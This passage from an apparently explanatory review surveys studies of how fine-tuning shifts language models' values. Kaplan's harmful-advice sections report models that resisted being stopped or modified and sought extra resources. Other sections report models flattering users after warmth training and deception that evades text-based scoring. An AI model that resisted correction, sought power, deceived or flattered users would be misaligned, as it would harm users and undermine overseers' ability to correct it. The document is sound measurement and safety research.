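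Bhatia and colleagues then trained their fine-tuned copies on two public sets of preference pairs, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using PPO, DPO and SimPO. They report little or no drift. The table shows how the probability of each stance changed after training on UltraFeedback.

| Method and stance | Abortion | Immigration | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, support | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.20 |
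| PPO, neutral | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| PPO, oppose | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| DPO, support | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| DPO, neutral | −0.13 | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| DPO, oppose | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| SimPO, support | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.27 |
| SimPO, neutral | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.24 |
| SimPO, oppose | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.03 |

"Minimal" fairly describes 0.05 but not 0.27. On climate change, PPO and SimPO each raised support by more than the 0.15 that Alpaca added on immigration. The share of neutral answers also fell in all nine cases. Each share is based on 250 answers, and two samples of that size from an unchanged model would seldom differ by more than 0.09. Eight of the nine falls were larger, so preference optimization probably made the models take sides more often.

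Still, most of these shifts are well below 0.38. Bhatia and colleagues suspected that they were small because the two answers in a standard pair often differ only in style or tone. To test this, they had a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained some copies on pairs in which the supportive answer was the chosen one, and others on the same pairs with the labels swapped.

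The same pairs had very different effects depending on the training method. When the supportive answers were the chosen ones, DPO raised the smallest Llama's support on immigration by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15, while PPO left it unchanged. When the labels were swapped, PPO lowered support by only 0.02, while DPO moved the model partway toward opposition. (The paper gives 0.46 for the DPO shift but labels it as a change in support, which contradicts its own description.) Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a weaker penalty did allow larger shifts.

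DPO can produce unequal results even if the model doesn't resist learning either side. If training multiplies the odds of the chosen stance by ten, a stance that starts at 30 percent rises to 81 percent, while one that starts at 5 percent rises to only 34 percent. The training effect on the odds is the same in both cases, but the chosen stance becomes dominant only where it started out more common.

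### Olmo 3 at each stage of training

The nonprofit Ai2 publishes the training data for its Olmo models and checkpoints from each stage, so outsiders can follow a complete assistant through training rather than build a small one. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels ranked the values of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct at five points: the base model, two rounds of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning. They used the questions in which two values conflict, with the values merged into 265 groups.

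Safety-related values such as "trauma responsiveness" rose in the ranking during supervised fine-tuning and fell during DPO. The second round of supervised fine-tuning and DPO changed the ranking most. Reinforcement learning changed it least, perhaps because its rewards came only from tasks with checkable answers. The fall in safety-related values fits a general warning from Ai2 (2026) that preference training can improve a model overall and still weaken a safeguard in a particular context.

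This seems to contradict Bhatia and colleagues, who found that preference optimization did little. Much of the conflict probably comes from the different questions the two studies used. Sun and colleagues report that most of the change during DPO came from Olmo refusing less, and many of their questions contain requests that a model might refuse. Bhatia and colleagues' 550 questions ask for opinions, so a model could become much more willing to help with a risky request while keeping the same stance on immigration.

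The two sets of results are also more alike than their summaries suggest. In both, models held back less after preference optimization. Olmo declined fewer requests, and the Llama and Qwen copies gave fewer neutral answers. A neutral answer isn't the same as a refusal, so the similarity may be a coincidence. The preference data differed too, and Olmo's pairs may have contained more contrast in values than UltraFeedback's. Someone could test this by putting the 550 questions to Olmo's public checkpoints, which would require no new training.

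Sun and colleagues also tried to predict the changes from the DPO data alone, before any training. For each preference pair, they recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text, and subtracted those for the rejected answer from those for the chosen one. The average over the dataset gives the direction in which the pairs push. They derived a direction for each value from sample answers that favor or oppose it, and multiplied the two:

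predicted change for a value = (average of chosen − rejected) · (direction of the value)

Ranking the 265 values by this number gave a Spearman correlation of 0.741 with the changes that DPO caused. Values linked to refusal tend to move together, so a method that detected only that the data would make Olmo refuse less could have achieved much of the same correlation. Sun and colleagues say their method probably did this, and their results on other models and datasets were mixed.

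In one experiment, Olmo became less safe after it was trained on pairs meant to teach harmlessness, in which the chosen answers were safer than the rejected ones. The chosen answers were still less safe than those Olmo already gave, so imitating them made it worse. The labels on a preference dataset are therefore not enough to predict its effect, which also depends on the model's current answers.

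In another test, they swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 16,000 of Olmo's DPO pairs so that the data encouraged more refusals. The values changed more than with the original labels. Olmo had already learned to refuse during supervised fine-tuning, so this fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that DPO had more effect when it reinforced an existing tendency.

### Measured doses of harmful advice

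Kaplan varied only the share of subtly harmful answers in the training data, from zero to 100 percent. The other answers were correct. Every training set had the same 6,000 medical questions, and each set with a larger share of harmful answers included all the harmful answers from the sets with smaller shares. The amount of training stayed the same.

The baseline was the copy trained only on correct advice, because fine-tuning on harmless material also changes a model's behavior. Training on correct advice lowered the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B refused harmful requests by 19 points relative to the unmodified model, and lowered the rate for Qwen3.5-9B with its reasoning off by 31 points. If the unmodified models had been the baseline, these drops would also have been attributed to the harmful advice.

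In Kaplan's preliminary run, Qwen became considerably more inclined to take extra resources after training on entirely harmful advice, and its self-interest score fell by 18 points. Its acceptance of being stopped or modified also fell by about 16 points, though that result was borderline. Its average score across seven dimensions fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, so an overall safety score would have shown no detectable change. The other dimensions had only about 25 prompts each, so smaller changes there may have gone unnoticed.

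For the main experiment, the table shows how far the self-interest score fell, in percentage points, compared with the copy trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | not trained |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | not trained |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

Reasoning masked much of the harmful data's effect on Qwen. With reasoning on, the model seemed to resist the data until it made up nearly all of the training set. With reasoning off and the same weights, the copy trained on 75 percent harmful data scored 30 points lower than the control copy. It also gave harmful answers to 42 percent of new medical questions, compared with 2 percent with reasoning on. Llama, which has no reasoning phase, also drifted heavily at 75 percent.

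The results extended beyond medicine. Training on risky rather than prudent financial advice lowered Llama's self-interest score by 41 points. It lowered Qwen's by only 6 with reasoning on, and that drop disappeared when Kaplan excluded replies that took no position.

### Why reasoning kept the change out of the answers

Reasoning raises all of Qwen's scores, so there is less room at the top of the scale for differences to show. This explains only part of the result. With reasoning off, the 75 percent dose lowered the share of aligned answers from 87.8 to 57.4 percent, which divided the odds by 5.3. If the odds had fallen by the same factor with reasoning on, the share would have dropped from 96.6 to about 84 percent. Kaplan would easily have detected that 12-point fall, but measured a fall of about 1 point.

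The model might also reason its way to a harmful plan and then write an innocent answer. To check this, Kaplan had the judge score the end of the reasoning as well. At the 75 percent dose, the end of the reasoning was aligned in 94.8 percent of cases, about the same as the answers. Harmful reasoning led to an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 cases. This check is rough because the judge hadn't been validated on reasoning, but it gives no sign that the model was hiding harmful plans.

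Kaplan also limited how much the model could reason before answering. At the 75 percent dose, self-interest fell by 21 points with no reasoning and by 5 points after 256 tokens, roughly a long paragraph. At 100 percent, it fell by 40 points with no reasoning and by 20 after 256 tokens, and longer reasoning never reduced the fall below about 16 points.

Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of dots, or with a repeated sentence, also seemed to help. In that run, the fall at the 75 percent dose was 23 points with no reasoning, 15 with either kind of filler, and 5 with the model's own reasoning. Only one of the four comparisons between filler and no reasoning was statistically significant, so the effect of filler is uncertain.

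The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mostly changed how Qwen answers when it answers directly. Reasoning may also give Qwen's original safety training more influence over the answer. Kaplan suggests training on the same advice with reasoning included. If the drift then appeared with reasoning on at lower doses, the format of the original examples would be the more likely explanation.

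### Internal readings compared with answers

Kaplan also measured the models' activations, using code from other researchers. For each of seven traits, the code finds a direction that separates responses showing the trait from responses that don't, and measures how far fine-tuning has moved the model along it. Of these traits, power-seeking is the closest to self-interest. The table gives each of Qwen's measurements as a percentage of its value at the full dose.

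| Harmful share | Internal power-seeking reading | Fall in self-interest score, reasoning off | Fall in self-interest score, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 11% | 0% |
| 50% | 49% | 35% | 7% |
| 75% | 71% | 71% | 10% |
| 90% | 94% | 84% | 72% |

The internal reading and the answers without reasoning rise roughly together. Someone who read only the answers with reasoning on would have missed a change that was already well advanced inside the model. But Kaplan took the internal readings with reasoning off, before the model wrote anything, so they show what the weights had learned and not what happens inside the model while it reasons.

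Internal readings can also be misleading, because they may partly reflect the subject of the training. Training on correct medical advice alone shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading, and the further shift from harmful advice was only about half as large. Yet the control copy, trained on correct advice, was no more self-interested in its answers. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a narrow subject creates strong biases in a model's activations, from which researchers can work out what the subject was.

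The practical lesson for anyone who has only the models' text is to test both versions with reasoning on and off. Answers without reasoning showed most of what the internal readings did, and were a better guide to whether the change was harmful. A result with reasoning on applies only to that setting, so if a company turns reasoning off to save money, the model may behave rather differently than it did in testing.

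Some commercial models don't allow users to turn reasoning off. Users of these models only receive answers produced with reasoning, so measuring those answers still accurately measures expressed values, but it can't support the claim that training left the model's tendencies unchanged. Comparing the shortest and longest reasoning settings is a partial check, but Kaplan's results suggest that even brief reasoning can keep most of a moderate change out of the answers.

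### Side effects of training in a chosen value

Developers also deliberately train models to express particular values. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, tried this with 15 values, including empathy, honesty, creativity and, for comparison, deception and violence. They took preference pairs from four public datasets and kept those in which a judge found the value in only one of the two answers. They marked that answer as preferred, even if the original raters had rejected it. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of each of eight open models for each value.

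They also tested a system prompt that told the model to express the value. The table shows the share of answers in which the judge found the target value, averaged across the 15 values.

| Model | Neither | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, base | 1.4% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 2.8% | 16.2% | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |
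| Mistral Instruct | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |

In the finished assistants, training alone added less than two points, and most of the change came from the prompt. Training mattered more for the base models, which did not respond to the prompt until they had been trained.

Arora and colleagues compared models that were both trained and prompted to express a particular value with the original models, which had neither the training nor the prompt. As a side effect, the models for every value showed more empathy toward the user and validated what the user said more. They refused harmful requests more often when the value was empathy, honesty or legality, and less often when it was violence, deception or creativity. The drop was largest for creativity, a seemingly harmless value, but the instruction to be creative may account for much of it. Giving the original models the same prompts would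 separate the effects of the training from those of the prompt.

The copies fine-tuned to express creativity also expressed innovation, those fine-tuned for justice also expressed fairness, and those fine-tuned for honesty also expressed respect and transparency. Some of these additional values may only reflect how the responses were labeled, since a judge can reasonably find both justice and fairness in the same sentence. Honesty and respect are less alike, so that pair is better evidence that training one value affected another.

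Deception is hard to measure by scoring text because a successful deception looks honest. When post-trained models were told and trained to express deception, the judge's most frequent label was transparency. Arora and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier safety training outweighed the deception training, and that may be right. But the judge might have given the same label if the deception training had worked.

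The studies have conflicting results on the effect of β, the setting in DPO that controls how closely a model stays to its starting point. Arora and colleagues found that a smaller β usually made the target value more frequent. When the target was creativity, its share was 51 percent at a β of 0.01 and 10 percent at 0.9. Bhatia and colleagues, however, found less drift with a smaller β. The DPO formula is more consistent with Arora and colleagues' result, because with a small β the model has to move further from its starting point before the loss levels off.

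Training a model to have a desirable trait can also make it worse in other ways. Arora and colleagues cite Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who trained several models, including GPT-4, to be warmer. The models then flattered users more and made more factual errors. A study of drift that measured only warmth would have detected the intended change but missed these two side effects.

### A moral questionnaire that moved the wrong way

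Vaugrante and colleagues provide a hard test for questionnaires because they changed models in ways that were obvious from the models' answers. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), they fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. Earlier research had shown that such training can make a model broadly harmful, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then trained the same fine-tuned models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect.

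At each stage, the models completed the 36-item questionnaire that Atari and colleagues developed to measure moral foundations. A negative score means the model leaned toward the original model's usual side of a foundation, such as care rather than harm, and a positive score means it leaned toward the other side. A judge also rated how harmful the answers to 320 provocative prompts were, and the table shows these ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

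| Training material and measure | Original | After harmful training | After corrective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, harmfulness | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Trivia, questionnaire | −0.17 | +0.09 | −0.30 |
| Code, harmfulness | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Code, questionnaire | −0.17 | −0.29 | −0.12 |

The questionnaire detected the harmful trivia training. After the code training, the models' answers became over five times as harmful, but the questionnaire score moved the wrong way, further toward the original model's side. After corrective training, the trivia copies scored as more firmly moral than the original models, although their answers were still six times as harmful.

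Vaugrante and colleagues blame ambiguous items in the questionnaire. They also note that the code copies often replied with code or irrelevant text, which would make any questionnaire hard to score. The harmfulness figures include only the worst of ten answers to each prompt, so they exaggerate how harmful a typical answer was. That bias applies to every stage, however, so it can't explain why the two measures moved in opposite directions.

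The researchers also asked the models to rate their own harmfulness. Across 15 versions, these ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the judge's, which suggests that asking a model about itself can be a useful warning. But self-ratings would have been a poor way to confirm a repair, because corrective training lowered the trivia copies' self-rating from 0.62 to 0.14, while the harmfulness of their answers fell only from 0.71 to 0.43.

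### From small models to commercial releases

GPT-4.1 is a commercial model, but the other experiments used open models with between 3 and 13 billion weights. The evidence doesn't clearly show that small models are easier to change, or that experiments on them therefore overstate the danger. After the trivia training, the full GPT-4.1 was the most harmful at 0.80, but the smallest version, at 0.73, was more harmful than the middle one, at 0.60. Kaplan cites a study in which harmful medical training had much weaker effects on an 8-billion-weight model than on one with 32 billion.

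The exact numbers are therefore unlikely to carry over to other models. Qwen with its reasoning on withstood harmful data up to a share of 75 percent, but that is not enough reason to expect the same of a large commercial model. Even for Qwen, the evidence for a sudden change at 90 percent comes from only one training run at each of the highest shares below 100 percent. The size of preference optimization's effect also depends on the preference pairs, the method and the model's earlier training, which commercial developers mostly keep private.

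Generalizing about what can happen is safer. Datasets that nobody chose for their values can change a model's stances, and an average can hide a large shift in one dimension. One confirmed case of either is enough reason to check for it in any model. The side effects of harmless training may matter most to ordinary businesses, since many companies fine-tune on correct answers to their customers' questions and few on bad medical advice. Kaplan's copies trained on correct advice refused fewer harmful requests, a change that a company might never test for.

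Deliberate experiments also use more concentrated training than commercial updates do. Thousands of examples on one subject push the model in the same direction, so the effect is easier to detect and trace. A new release may combine millions of examples that push in different directions, along with new pretraining text and a new system prompt. If it takes sides more often than its predecessor, preference optimization is a plausible cause because it had that effect in the experiments, but different supervised examples or a changed instruction in the system prompt could also explain it. To find out, the developer would have to remove one of these, train the model again and repeat the test. Outsiders can attempt this with Olmo, but only Anthropic can do it with Claude and only OpenAI can do it with GPT.
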